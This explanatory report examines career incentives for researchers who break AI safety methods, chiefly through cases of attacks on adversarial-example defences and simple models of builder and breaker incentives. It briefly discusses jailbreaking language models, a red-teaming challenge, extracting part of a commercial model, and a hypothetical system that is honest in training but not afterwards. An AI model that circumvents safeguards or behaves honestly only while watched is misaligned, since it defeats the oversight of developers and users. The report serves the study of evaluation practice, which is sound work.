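# Career credit and incentives for breaking methods and reporting failures in AI safety

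## What it means to break a method, and what counts as credit

AI safety researchers propose methods for keeping AI systems safe and robust, and some also show that such methods fail. In May 2024, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined a defence that a leading computer security conference had just accepted. He changed one line of its evaluation code, and the accuracy that the defence was meant to protect fell to 0%. The researchers who proposed it revised the code three times, and Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke each revision.

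In this report, a builder is someone who proposes a method, and a breaker is someone who tries to show that it fails. Breaking takes time and skill, and people do it partly for rewards such as a publication, a salary, or the respect of colleagues. When the rewards are poor, fewer people look for flaws, and flawed safeguards stay in use longer.

### One failure against all possible failures

Carlini targeted a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. The builder of such a defence states how large an alteration it can withstand. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the attacker can usually change each pixel by at most 0.3. A classifier f is robust at an image x with correct label y if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within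 the limit. Robust accuracy is the share of test images at which the classifier is robust.

Nobody can try every δ, so builders run an attack, which is an automated search for a harmful δ, and report the share of images on which the search found nothing. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better search can only lower it, so a builder who searches badly gets an inflated number. This is why there is demand for adaptive evaluation, a test designed against one particular defence rather than a rerun of standard attacks. Carlini (2024) argues in *Why I attack* that no benchmark can replace adaptive evaluation, because the only attack that matters is the one built for the defence in question.

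Builders and breakers have very unequal tasks, because a claim that a method has no failures within some range can be refuted with a single failure. If the builder instead claims a percentage, the breaker needs one failure on each of enough images to refute it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) makes this asymmetry part of the case that the field judges defences more harshly than attacks.

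A single input can show that a whole evaluation is wrong. The paper that Carlini criticised in 2024 claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5. That attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey one, with every pixel at 0.5. The classifier has to give the grey image some label, and with ten digits, that label is right about a tenth of the time. Any claim well above 10% therefore had to be a mistake, and a referee could have seen this without running any code.

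For language models the range is much harder to write down, because an attacker can type anything and people disagree about which answers are harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has moved on to less clearly defined problems after a decade of slow progress on the simple ones. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2024) quotes Carlini as saying that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned by having it refuse the obvious question, but that there are "a million and one ways" to ask that question again.

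Companies look for those other ways by red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make an AI system fail. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. In a two-month exercise that Willison describes, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a "universal" success only if the guarded model answered all ten in detail. Nine answers did not meet that standard, though an outsider might well have called the safeguard broken.

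A builder can also avoid being refuted by claiming nothing definite. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, recalls Carlini's objection that the paper on InstaHide, a privacy scheme, called it private without defining privacy, so no attack could contradict the claim. The honest way to lighten the builder's burden is to narrow the claim. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested other people's safeguards, recommends confining claims to a well-defined threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. A mathematical proof would establish a claim across its whole range, but Zhang notes that methods with such guarantees often do not scale cleanly from small models to larger ones.

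### Five kinds of work

"It doesn't work" can describe quite different achievements. One is a new attack on a system that nobody claimed was secure. For example, Carlini and his co-authors recovered part of a ChatGPT model through OpenAI's public interface for a few hundred dollars. They showed that this sort of theft is possible, but they didn't refute a paper, because their target was a commercial product and not a published defence.

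A break, in the strict sense, demonstrates that a specific published method does not do what its authors claim, as in the 2024 case. A break depends on the builder having made a claim, and once it exists it is easy to check, because anyone with the code can run it. Breakers do make mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a refutation of a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", in which the refuters later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

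Researchers in alignment theory work out on paper how one might train an AI system to do what people intend, so there is often no code to run. A builder describes a training procedure and argues that it would produce, say, an honest system. The breaker answers with a counterexample, which is a consistent description of a case where the procedure would fail, such as a system that answers honestly throughout training and stops afterwards. Here too one case is enough, but somebody has to judge whether it is consistent and whether such a far-fetched case should count.

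A failed replication, an attempt to reproduce a published result that does not obtain it, reverses the asymmetry. The original authors need only one set-up in which their result appears, while the replicator has to persuade readers that the fault lies with the result rather than the attempt. Often the attempt is at fault. In *Fabien's Shortform*, Fabien informally re-tested a published method for training a language model to refuse misuse. He then added a correction saying that he had trusted an automated judge's verdicts, whereas the paper's authors had filtered theirs by hand and had said so.

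A result can also reproduce perfectly and still be misleading, so refuting it doesn't require a failed replication. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of papers predicting that generative models will degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. Critics replied that the prediction depends on training each new model only on its predecessor's output, and they found little or no degradation when they mixed in real data.

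The last case is an author who reports that their own method or research programme did not work. Most such failures go unreported. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) says that he starts perhaps five times as many papers as he finishes, and he advises quickly abandoning a project that is not working. That is sensible for the researcher, who saves time, but anyone who later has the same idea will have to rediscover the problem.

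### How conferences decide

Researchers discuss conference acceptance more than any other kind of credit, since machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences and less in journals. Authors submit a paper, several referees score it, the authors reply, and senior committee members recommend a decision. At NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, referees in 2026 had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews, authors had five days in July to reply, and decisions followed on 24 September, according to the conference's published calendar. Places are scarce. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that the main computer vision conference accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions.

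Whether a conference accepts a paper depends a good deal on luck. Lecture slides from Stanford describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees reviewed the same tenth of the submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 51%. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that figure would have been about 75%, so their decisions were more consistent than chance, but not by much.

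In four weeks, reviewers can judge whether a paper is clear and its argument plausible, but they can rarely attack the method. Schaeffer and colleagues say that in their experience, finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer. An accepted defence has therefore usually been read but not seriously tested, and that testing happens after acceptance, if at all.

The criteria also matter for papers that break methods. Referees assess quality, clarity, significance and originality, and under the NeurIPS guidelines new insight into existing methods counts as originality. In 2026 the conference also added a "Negative Results" type of paper, but the result must contradict something widely believed. A careful break of a defence that experts already distrusted would be unlikely to qualify, even if many engineers were about to deploy that defence.

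### What credit buys, and for whom

Institutions measure research output by counting accepted papers. MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, advertised 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 16 of them at workshops. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that in March 2026, during a dispute over US sanctions, the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would not count papers from that conference as representative work in its evaluations, which implies that it normally does. A doctoral student needs acceptances to get the next post, and in many departments to finish the degree. A laboratory employee is paid either way, but a published paper is one of the few parts of the job they can take to another employer. An independent researcher has no institution's name to rely on, so acceptance gives them a credential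 that strangers recognise.

Citations come later than referees' scores and measure something different. *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire* reports that the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014 looked back at roughly 400 papers they had accepted and found little relation between referees' quality scores and later citations. Most citations come too late for a student who will be looking for work in two years. An employee can use them as evidence of influence outside the company, and an independent researcher can show them to a grant-maker. But citations do not record approval, because a paper that breaks a defence has to cite it and so raises the citation count of the work it refutes.

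People who break methods may be paid through salaries, grants, prizes or bounties. A bounty is a payment offered in advance for reporting a flaw that meets stated rules. A few thousand dollars matters more to a doctoral student on a stipend than to a researcher on a laboratory salary. An independent researcher may need it for rent, in which case the terms matter as much as the amount. A bounty pays nothing for three months of competent searching that finds no flaw, even though that search is some evidence that the safeguard holds.

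A job solves that problem by paying for the search whatever the result. For a student or an independent researcher, a good break can show employers what they can do. Someone already at a laboratory may hope for promotion or more freedom to choose targets. *Nicholas Carlini*, a mentor profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as a research scientist at Anthropic who "likes to break things". His career is a poor guide to anyone else's odds, because by his own count he had broken over 30 published defences by 2024.

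Breaking a method can lower a researcher's standing among peers as well as raise it. Carlini writes that several people he respects tried to talk him out of publishing his 2024 criticism. An established researcher can ignore that kind of pressure, but a student has more to fear because the method's builder may referee the student's next paper or sit on a hiring committee. Inside a lab, the builder may be a colleague, and the method may be protecting the employer's product. Independent researchers have few ways to get introductions and access except through goodwill.

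### Two opposed complaints

Researchers disagree about whether people who break methods get too little credit or too much. Schaeffer and colleagues think they get too little. They say referees are often indifferent to the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to it. They describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had outperformed a badly tuned rival. He said publicly that the community would not value a paper on the subject, and he never documented the finding outside Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that part of their case rests on anecdotes because systematic evidence is lacking.

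Zhang makes the opposite complaint, that the field rewards people who discover vulnerabilities more than people who repair them. Some researchers who develop attacks partly agree. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando complains about the number of papers on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to give answers that its makers trained it to refuse. Rando distinguishes work that exposes a new vulnerability from work that raises the success rate of a known attack by 5%, and argues that researchers should mostly stop producing the second kind.

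These complaints can be reconciled. Zhang counts as an attack paper any paper whose main contribution is to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting vulnerabilities. That definition covers both a break of a named defence and the 5% improvement, and the field could easily give too much credit for one and too little for the other. The credit for a break also changes over time. Carlini writes that breaking image defences won him a few best paper awards a decade ago, and that although he is better at it now, he does not expect to win another.

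## Why a researcher gains little by testing their own method to failure

A researcher who breaks their own defence usually loses a paper, while breaking someone else's may produce one. Carlini (2020) made this argument in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen more defences. He wrote that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because "people don't accept negative results" and a successful attack would leave nothing to publish.

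Strong attacks take time to develop, and Carlini thought builders with limited time skip them when nobody requires them and the best possible outcome is a negative result. He did not accuse anyone of cheating. He also blamed the difficulty of attacking, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security, and a shortage of referees who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. He estimated that the three main machine-learning conferences received between fifty and a hundred defences in each recent round, so a few would get through by luck. Builders could not easily protect themselves by claiming less, because in his view referees rejected defences that claimed to work only against limited attackers.

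Better training would help researchers attack their own methods, but it would do much less to change their incentives. A researcher who knows how to run a strong attack may still be better off not running it.

### The builder's choice in numbers

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A builder has finished a method and must decide whether to test it hard before submitting it. The method has a serious flaw with probability p. Testing takes effort worth c and finds the flaw, if there is one, with probability d. Publishing the method as sound is worth V, after allowing for the chance of rejection. An honest builder who finds a flaw gets a negative result worth N instead of V. If the builder publishes a flawed method, somebody exposes it with probability b, and the builder then loses L.

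Without the test, the builder can expect V − p·b·L. With it, the builder can expect p·d·N + (1 − p·d)·V − p·(1 − d)·b·L − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

gain from testing = p·d·(N + b·L − V) − c

The test changes what the builder does only if it finds a flaw, which happens with probability p·d. The builder then receives N and avoids an expected loss of b·L, but gives up V.

Suppose half of such methods are flawed (p = 0.5), a hard test finds four out of five flaws (d = 0.8), V = 10 and c = 1.

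| Situation | N | b | L | Gain from testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws rarely come out, negative results earn little | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | −4.2 |
| Flaws rarely come out, negative results earn more | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | −2.2 |
| Flaws usually come out and hurt, negative results earn little | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Flaws usually come out and hurt, negative results earn more | 6 | 0.9 | 10 | +1.0 |

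In the first situation, the builder would be 3.2 worse off even if testing took no time, so lack of time is not the main obstacle there. Testing more skilfully also increases the builder's loss. If d were only 0.2, the builder would lose 1.8 by testing instead of 4.2, because a weak attack rarely finds anything that would stop the paper. This is Carlini's complaint that it's hard to persuade people to do something when doing it well leaves them worse off.

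With these values of p, d, V and c, a researcher gains from testing only if N + b·L exceeds 12.5. Greater rewards for negative results aren't enough alone, and neither is more frequent and damaging exposure, but the two together are enough.

Readers would gain a lot from the test. If nobody tests, half the published methods are flawed, but the share drops to one in six if every builder tests and withholds the methods that fail. That benefit goes to other people, so it doesn't add to what the builder gains from testing.

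The model leaves out some things that could make testing more attractive. Referees might give extra credit to a method that has survived a serious attack, though in the first situation that extra credit would have to exceed 7, on top of the 10 for publication. A builder might also repair the flaw and publish the improved version, which amounts to a higher N. But repairs take time and can fail, as they did for the defence whose three revisions Carlini broke in 2024.

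Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety, but evidence from other fields suggests that N is small. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of social-science experiments in which roughly two-thirds of the null results were never written up. In the same study, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null ones to be published, according to *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026). Much of the loss therefore happens before peer review.

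Lee also cites a case closer to AI, a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak baselines. When psychology journals promised to publish a study whatever it found, which in the model sets N equal to V, 44% of results were positive, compared with 96% in ordinary papers. Some of that gap may reflect which hypotheses people choose to submit under such a promise.

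### The outsider's choice and the priority rule

A researcher who tries to break someone else's method has no V to lose. Their expected gain is the probability that the break succeeds, times the probability that a venue accepts the paper, times the credit it earns, minus the effort involved, measured in the same units as credit. If half of attempts succeed, a quarter of the resulting papers are accepted, and an accepted paper earns 10 units of credit, an attempt is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.25 units of effort. This favours specialists, who succeed more often and can reuse their tools.

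Outsiders' choices also determine b in the builder's model. If breaking methods is poorly rewarded, few people do it, flaws rarely come out, and builders have less reason to test. In turn, if builders tested thoroughly, outsiders would find flaws in only one published method in six and would have less reason to look. Some flawed methods would probably survive even under quite generous rewards.

Researchers who are second to try breaking a method also have less to gain, because the priority rule gives scientific credit to whoever reports a finding first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that this credit is mainly prestige, and that scientists now establish priority through peer-reviewed publication. Once someone has published a break, breaking the same defence again adds little that counts as new. If the first person searched competently and found nothing, they probably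 published nothing, so the next person doesn't know that anyone has looked. A researcher who checks whether a published break is correct can also expect little credit.

Romero makes the corresponding argument about experiments. A successful replication is not novel, and although a failed one ought to earn credit for proving somebody wrong, a null result in classical statistics is usually inconclusive, so journals are reluctant to publish it. He gives the example of Daryl Bem, a psychologist who in 2011 published apparent evidence of extrasensory perception in a leading journal. Three laboratories tried to replicate one of his effects and failed. The same journal rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications, whatever the result, and a second journal rejected it for the same reason. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) argues that in the fields with a replication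 crisis, nobody is explicitly responsible for confirming results or rewarded for doing so.

Romero's point about novelty applies fully to breaks of AI defences. His point about inconclusive evidence applies mostly to attempts that find no flaw, since a working attack is easy to check.

Many scientists worry about being beaten to a result, according to ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021). Hill and Stein (2020), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a public archive of protein structures to identify teams racing to solve the same structure. The losing teams were only about 2.5% less likely to publish. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that, across more than 1,600 races, the losers' papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. So the priority rule is milder in practice than "winner takes all". But these losers had done independent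 work before anyone announced the answer. Someone who starts checking a defence after another person has published a break can't claim that, and probably fares worse.

### What formal models of credit assume

Philosophers have built such models since at least 1990, and the early ones gave an optimistic view of ambition. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find a molecule's structure using one of two methods, only one of which can work. If n chemists use a method, it succeeds with probability q·(1 − e^(−kn)), where q is the method's intrinsic promise and k is how quickly its chance of success rises with extra chemists. Chemists who only want to use the better method all choose the same one, and if it is a dead end, the whole community fails.

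Chemists who want a prize divide themselves between the methods. Each person on the winning method has an equal chance of the prize, so some people switch when a method gets crowded. When k is large, the number of chemists on each method is proportional to its promise. With thirty chemists, k = 1, and promises of 0.6 and 0.3, everyone in the high-minded community works on the first method, and the community succeeds with probability 0.6. The prize-seekers split into twenty and ten, which raises their community's probability of success to about 0.9.

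*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first is an efficient way of spreading effort across research programmes. The argument, as Romero summarises it, assumes that the first discovery brings society all the benefit and the second brings none. The priority rule then draws more people to the most promising programmes.

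Both arguments concern the search for an answer and rest on the assumption that people can verify it. Kitcher explicitly assumes that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct, but nobody can do that for a newly published AI defence. Romero makes the same objection to Strevens. A winner contributes everything only if the finding holds up, and referees do not rerun experiments. When the biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer papers, it succeeded with 11%, and other scientists had cited the papers it could not reproduce about as often as the ones it could. If AI safety resembles that field, L is small even when b is not.

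Kevin Zollman's economic model, the subject of UC Irvine's *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), came to mixed conclusions about whether the desire for credit helps science. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, is more pessimistic about one particular choice, which is when to stop working and publish. His scientist works until the result has a probability r of holding up. A higher r takes longer, so the number of papers finished per year, λ(r), falls as r rises. Referees accept a correct paper with probability β and an erroneous one with probability α. If correct papers earn credit A and erroneous ones earn E, the scientist's credit per year is:

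C(r) = λ(r)·[β·r·A + α·(1 − r)·E]

The benefit to society has the same form, except that an erroneous paper is worth less to society than the credit its author gets for it. Heesen uses this to prove that the r that maximises credit is never higher than the r that is best for society, and is strictly lower outside some special cases.

His illustrative speed function is λ(r) = 1 − r². If β = 1, α = 0.5 and A = 1, and an erroneous paper earns its author 0.5 but is worth nothing to anyone else, then the best r for society is about 0.58, while an author who wants credit stops at about 0.48. Society's optimum is well short of certainty because perfect work would take forever.

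The gap disappears if referees never accept an erroneous paper, but referees in AI safety plainly accept some. The incentive to rush arises in Heesen's model even without a bias against negative results, so publishing more negative results would not remove it. This agrees with the second row of the table, where the builder was still better off not testing after a sixfold rise in N.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models scientists who never cheat and do not calculate which methods would help their careers. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often and train more of the people who found new laboratories. Careless methods produce more publishable positive results per year, so they spread, and the share of false discoveries rises. Replication slows this rise but does not stop it.

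Their real-world evidence is that statistical power in the behavioural sciences, meaning the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, did not improve over sixty years in which methodologists kept asking for larger studies. Carlini described a similar lack of improvement in defences. A year after he and many collaborators had published detailed advice on evaluating them, he found builders still making the same mistake, even when their papers argued at length that they had avoided it. Selection could explain this, but so could the difficulty of attacking a defence, and his case fits both equally well.

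### Curiosity and reputation

Researchers want more than credit. Many are curious whether their method works, and people who build safeguards may care a good deal whether those safeguards protect anyone. The builder's model can include these motives as an extra benefit of testing, which the builder gets whatever the test finds. To make testing worthwhile in the first situation, this benefit would have to exceed 4.2, which is more than two-fifths of the value of a publication. In the third, where flaws usually come out, it would only have to exceed 1. Ordinary curiosity could therefore be enough where other people are checking, but it would have to be unusually strong where nobody is.

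Researchers who care more about their reputation have a higher L, because being publicly wrong hurts them more. But L is weighted by the chance of exposure. With b at 0.2 and N at 1, L would have to exceed 57.5, nearly six times the value of the publication, for testing to be worthwhile. Concern for reputation can also discourage testing, since a researcher who wants to be known for methods that work has more to lose by withdrawing one.

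Kitcher allowed that motives such as perseverance and loyalty might help a community as much as ambition does. Heesen concedes that other motives might cancel the incentive to rush, but thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if they cancelled it exactly. His better reply is that credit also helps determine who stays in science, so careful researchers may be numerous and still lose jobs to people who publish faster. Smaldino likewise writes in Social Science Space that he believes most scientists are honest and interested in learning about the world, and that incentives can change a field's norms without anyone intending it.

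This reply depends on selection, which works only where employers hire on publication records, and only over enough rounds of students and new laboratories for habits to spread. Selection should be weaker in a company that pays people to attack its safeguards whether or not they publish, and stronger in a university department where a doctoral student who spent six months breaking their own defence competes with one who didn't try.

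## How attack papers on adversarial defences came to earn recognition

In research on adversarial examples, a few specialists have built careers on breaking other people's defences. The career of Carlini, whose best-known paper began with a rejection, is the easiest to follow because he has written about most of its turning points.

### The paper that Euro S&P turned down

In 2016, one of the more promising defences was defensive distillation. Its builders trained one network, then trained a second to imitate the first one's output probabilities, which cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini was a doctoral student at Berkeley, supervised by David Wagner. In July, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack made a distilled digit classifier give a wrong label of their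 choosing on 96.4% of images.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner followed this short note with a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image, whether or not the network had been distilled. The two researchers also released their code and urged anyone building a new defence to test it against these attacks before trusting it.

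Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalls that they first planned to send the paper to a workshop because they thought the attack was too simple to be impressive. The workshop then postponed its deadline, and they noticed that Euro S&P, a more respected security conference, had one a few days later. One Euro S&P referee wrote a single sentence telling them to try a machine-learning venue. The final reviews found "no real insights" and very limited contributions.

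The larger IEEE S&P conference accepted the paper and gave it the 2017 best student paper award, according to a copy of Carlini's Wikipedia entry. By August 2022, according to Carlini, it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a computer security conference.

Most of those citations probably come from the paper's usefulness to later researchers rather than its refutation of defensive distillation. People building new defences needed a strong attack to test them with, and the paper provided one, along with standard ways of measuring how much an image had changed. Carlini also says people read it as an introduction to the field. A researcher who shows only that one defence fails can't expect the same response.

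Carlini attributes his success mostly to luck. He picked the topic just as deep learning became fashionable, when many easy ideas were still untried, and he thinks somebody else would have done the work just as well. He also calls citations a terrible measure of impact, since his paper has more than several classic papers on code-breaking that he considers about a hundred times as important. Success let him take more risks, but people also came to expect important papers from him, and he mostly stopped writing less important ones.

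### A best paper award for breaking seven defences

Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences whose builders claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except for two that came with mathematical proofs. The paper also left out one defence whose builders claimed protection only against less informed attackers.

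Seven of the nine defences had the same flaw. Automated attacks usually follow a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the model's error. These seven defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the standard search failed even though harmful changes still existed nearby. New attacks that kept to the limits each builder had set defeated six of the defences almost completely, leaving them with accuracies of between 0% and 9% when tested on their own. The seventh was partly defeated and kept 55%.

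The other two defences relied on adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. One of them kept an accuracy of 47%, and Athalye and colleagues said their experiments did not invalidate its builders' claims. Their findings against the other seven are more believable because they did not reject every defence they examined.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" was named one of the two best papers of 2018 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The awards list gives no reasons, but besides breaking seven defences, the paper explained why they had failed and listed warning signs of the same flaw in other defences. One sign is that a weaker attack does better than a stronger one. Another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails. A referee can look for both in a paper's results without running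 any code.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

Builders responded to this criticism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences had undergone adaptive evaluation in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by early 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and broke every one. By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive evaluation.

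The thirteen defences weren't a random sample, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't imply a 100% failure rate for defences in general. The team picked defences that illustrated different ideas and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They reported on every defence they picked, so they didn't leave out any that withstood attack. They aimed to show that each builder had overestimated the defence's accuracy, not to reduce every accuracy to zero, although most of the defences turned out to add no robustness at all.

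Before submitting the paper, the breakers wrote to all the builders of the defences and offered them code or altered images to check. Every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which never replied. The builders' agreement is better evidence than the breakers' own figures, because the builders had good reason to object.

Unlike the 2018 paper, the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools. They built their attacks from methods already known in the field and concluded that builders were applying those methods incorrectly. Referees look for novelty, which makes it harder for breakers to get credit for this kind of work. The paper's novelty was in showing how the attacks were developed. Earlier attack papers had presented only the attack that finally worked and left out the negative results, so builders could copy the attack but couldn't see how its inventors had arrived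 at it. The 2020 paper takes readers through each case from the first reading to the final attack, and NeurIPS published it.

Two years later, Carlini complained in his lecture slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* that the field could not stop publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads". He conceded that researchers had become very good at evaluating defences properly if they tried hard. An undergraduate who breaks a published defence has something useful to show an employer, but an established researcher is unlikely to win prizes for a result that an undergraduate could achieve.

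Carlini's prizes fit this pattern. His website lists six best paper awards for his work on attacks. Judging by the titles given on Wikipedia, only the 2017 and 2018 awards were for breaking published defences. The four between 2021 and 2024 went to papers on other subjects, such as corrupting training data, auditing privacy methods, and stealing part of a commercial model.

### The 2024 case

In May 2024, Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, criticised a defence called Sabre. He saw that something was wrong before he had run any code.

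What gave Sabre away was its builders' impossible accuracy on MNIST digits when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, on the scale from 0 to 1, then

|xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

so plain grey is always within the attacker's limit, and with ten equally common digits,

robust accuracy ≤ 1/10 = 10%

and if some digits are more common than others, the ceiling is the share of the commonest one. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how anyone trained it.

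Carlini's paper on breaking the defence gives its claimed accuracy as about 92.66%, while his blog post gives it as just over 60%. GPT-4 read the higher figure off a screenshot when he asked it to find something suspicious in the results. The defence's builders replied that the bound was theoretically sound, but that no particular attack was guaranteed to find adversarial changes. Their reply is correct, but it concedes the main point, that the reported accuracy reflected a weak attack.

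Sabre's designers had also reported that on a set of spoken commands it was 83.57% accurate without an attack and over 95% accurate under some attacks. They attributed this to Sabre filtering out noise, including noise already in the recordings. Carlini answered that if this were right, leaving the recordings unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. A year earlier, the same conference had accepted a defence whose designers claimed it withstood changes of 2.5 to pixel values, though those values range only from 0 to 1.

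The builders accepted that Carlini's one-line correction brought Sabre's accuracy down to 0%, but then added a component that their paper had not described. They said it had always been part of the design and was too unimportant to mention. Carlini pointed out that the component was important, because the defence failed without it. He broke the new version by changing one more line. The builders answered that their fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but didn't supply one.

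Over the next six weeks he wrote to them six times. He then asked the programme chairs, who run the conference's paper selection, to help him get the information, but several exchanges with them also produced nothing. On 6 May, two weeks before the conference, he published his criticism.

The builders released new code on 27 May, with about 300 lines changed, and Carlini broke it the same day by disabling one line. His blog post ends with this third break, but his paper records a fourth. On 4 June the builders published a version without the component they had earlier called necessary, and said it was the code behind their original experiments. Another tiny change cut its accuracy to 4%, which is worse than guessing. Carlini sent the builders the altered images to check, but says they were unwilling to do so.

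The account of this correspondence comes only from Carlini, although he printed in full the reply from Sabre's builders to his technical criticisms. They say they took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks, and left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. That looks more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to deceive. But they still wrote in their paper that Sabre was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, and the referees accepted the claim.

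Carlini calls the first break so simple that it was "entirely uninteresting". He thought that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could have done it, and was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do so. This is less surprising given a breaker's incentives. An easy break of an implausible defence contains no new idea that a referee would reward, and the builders may take up months of the breaker's time by revising their code.

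He responded by offering his own reward. The next time one of four leading security conferences accepts a defence against adversarial examples, he will buy dinner for anyone who breaks it and sends him the attack before he publishes his own. The dinner will be at the next conference they both attend. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many such defences. In the fine print, he says that it isn't a race and that he would probably still buy dinner for someone whose good break came after his, unless it was something like a year late.

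A dinner is worth little money, but for a student, an evening with the best-known breaker in the field might be worth more than a minor publication. The terms also relax the priority rule, so breakers have less reason to rush. A few months later, Carlini co-wrote a refutation that was itself wrong.

### A refutation with a bug

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, against an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In November, Carlini, Tramèr and two others reported that an adaptive attack cut the defence's accuracy to nearly zero.

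Fort tried to reproduce the attack, got inconsistent results, and then read the team's code, which was in a private repository. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the permitted change from the previous round's image rather than from the original, so after n rounds a colour value could have moved by n × 8/255.

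Twenty rounds allow a change of 160/255, or about 0.63. From the sixteenth round on, the permitted change exceeds 0.5, which is enough for the attacker to turn every image plain grey. No classifier could do better than guess on such images, so even a perfect defence would fail the test.

The team's first author agreed with Fort on 10 December, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. The team then withdrew the near-zero figure and joined a second group that had been testing the same defence independently. In the corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) report that attacks within the proper limit cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is what the builders' published code achieves under a standard attack. The builders had overclaimed, but by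 less than the team first reported.

Before that correction appeared, Fort had measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger version of the defence, a result he called preliminary. Zhang and colleagues used the smaller version because the larger models and their training code weren't public. Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count as failures of the defence. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the model had labelled a road, and most people, choosing from a short list, also called it a road. If the change fools people too, the model's answer is arguably not a mistake. But he showed only two pictures, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own altered images had changed in ways a person could interpret.

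Most breakers would also have expected near-zero accuracy, so they would have had little reason to be suspicious of it. The corrected paper still says that all defences of this type, apart from adversarial training, have ended up broken.

Fort, the builder of the defence, found the bug in the attack. That makes sense, because a builder whose work is under attack has a lot to gain from checking the break, while an outsider gets little credit for it. But builders can only do this if they have the skill and can get the code. Zhang and colleagues, who thank Fort for finding the error, now recommend that breakers save their final images and check them with a separate program, which takes very little effort and would have caught the mistake.

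### Breaks of language models are harder to compare

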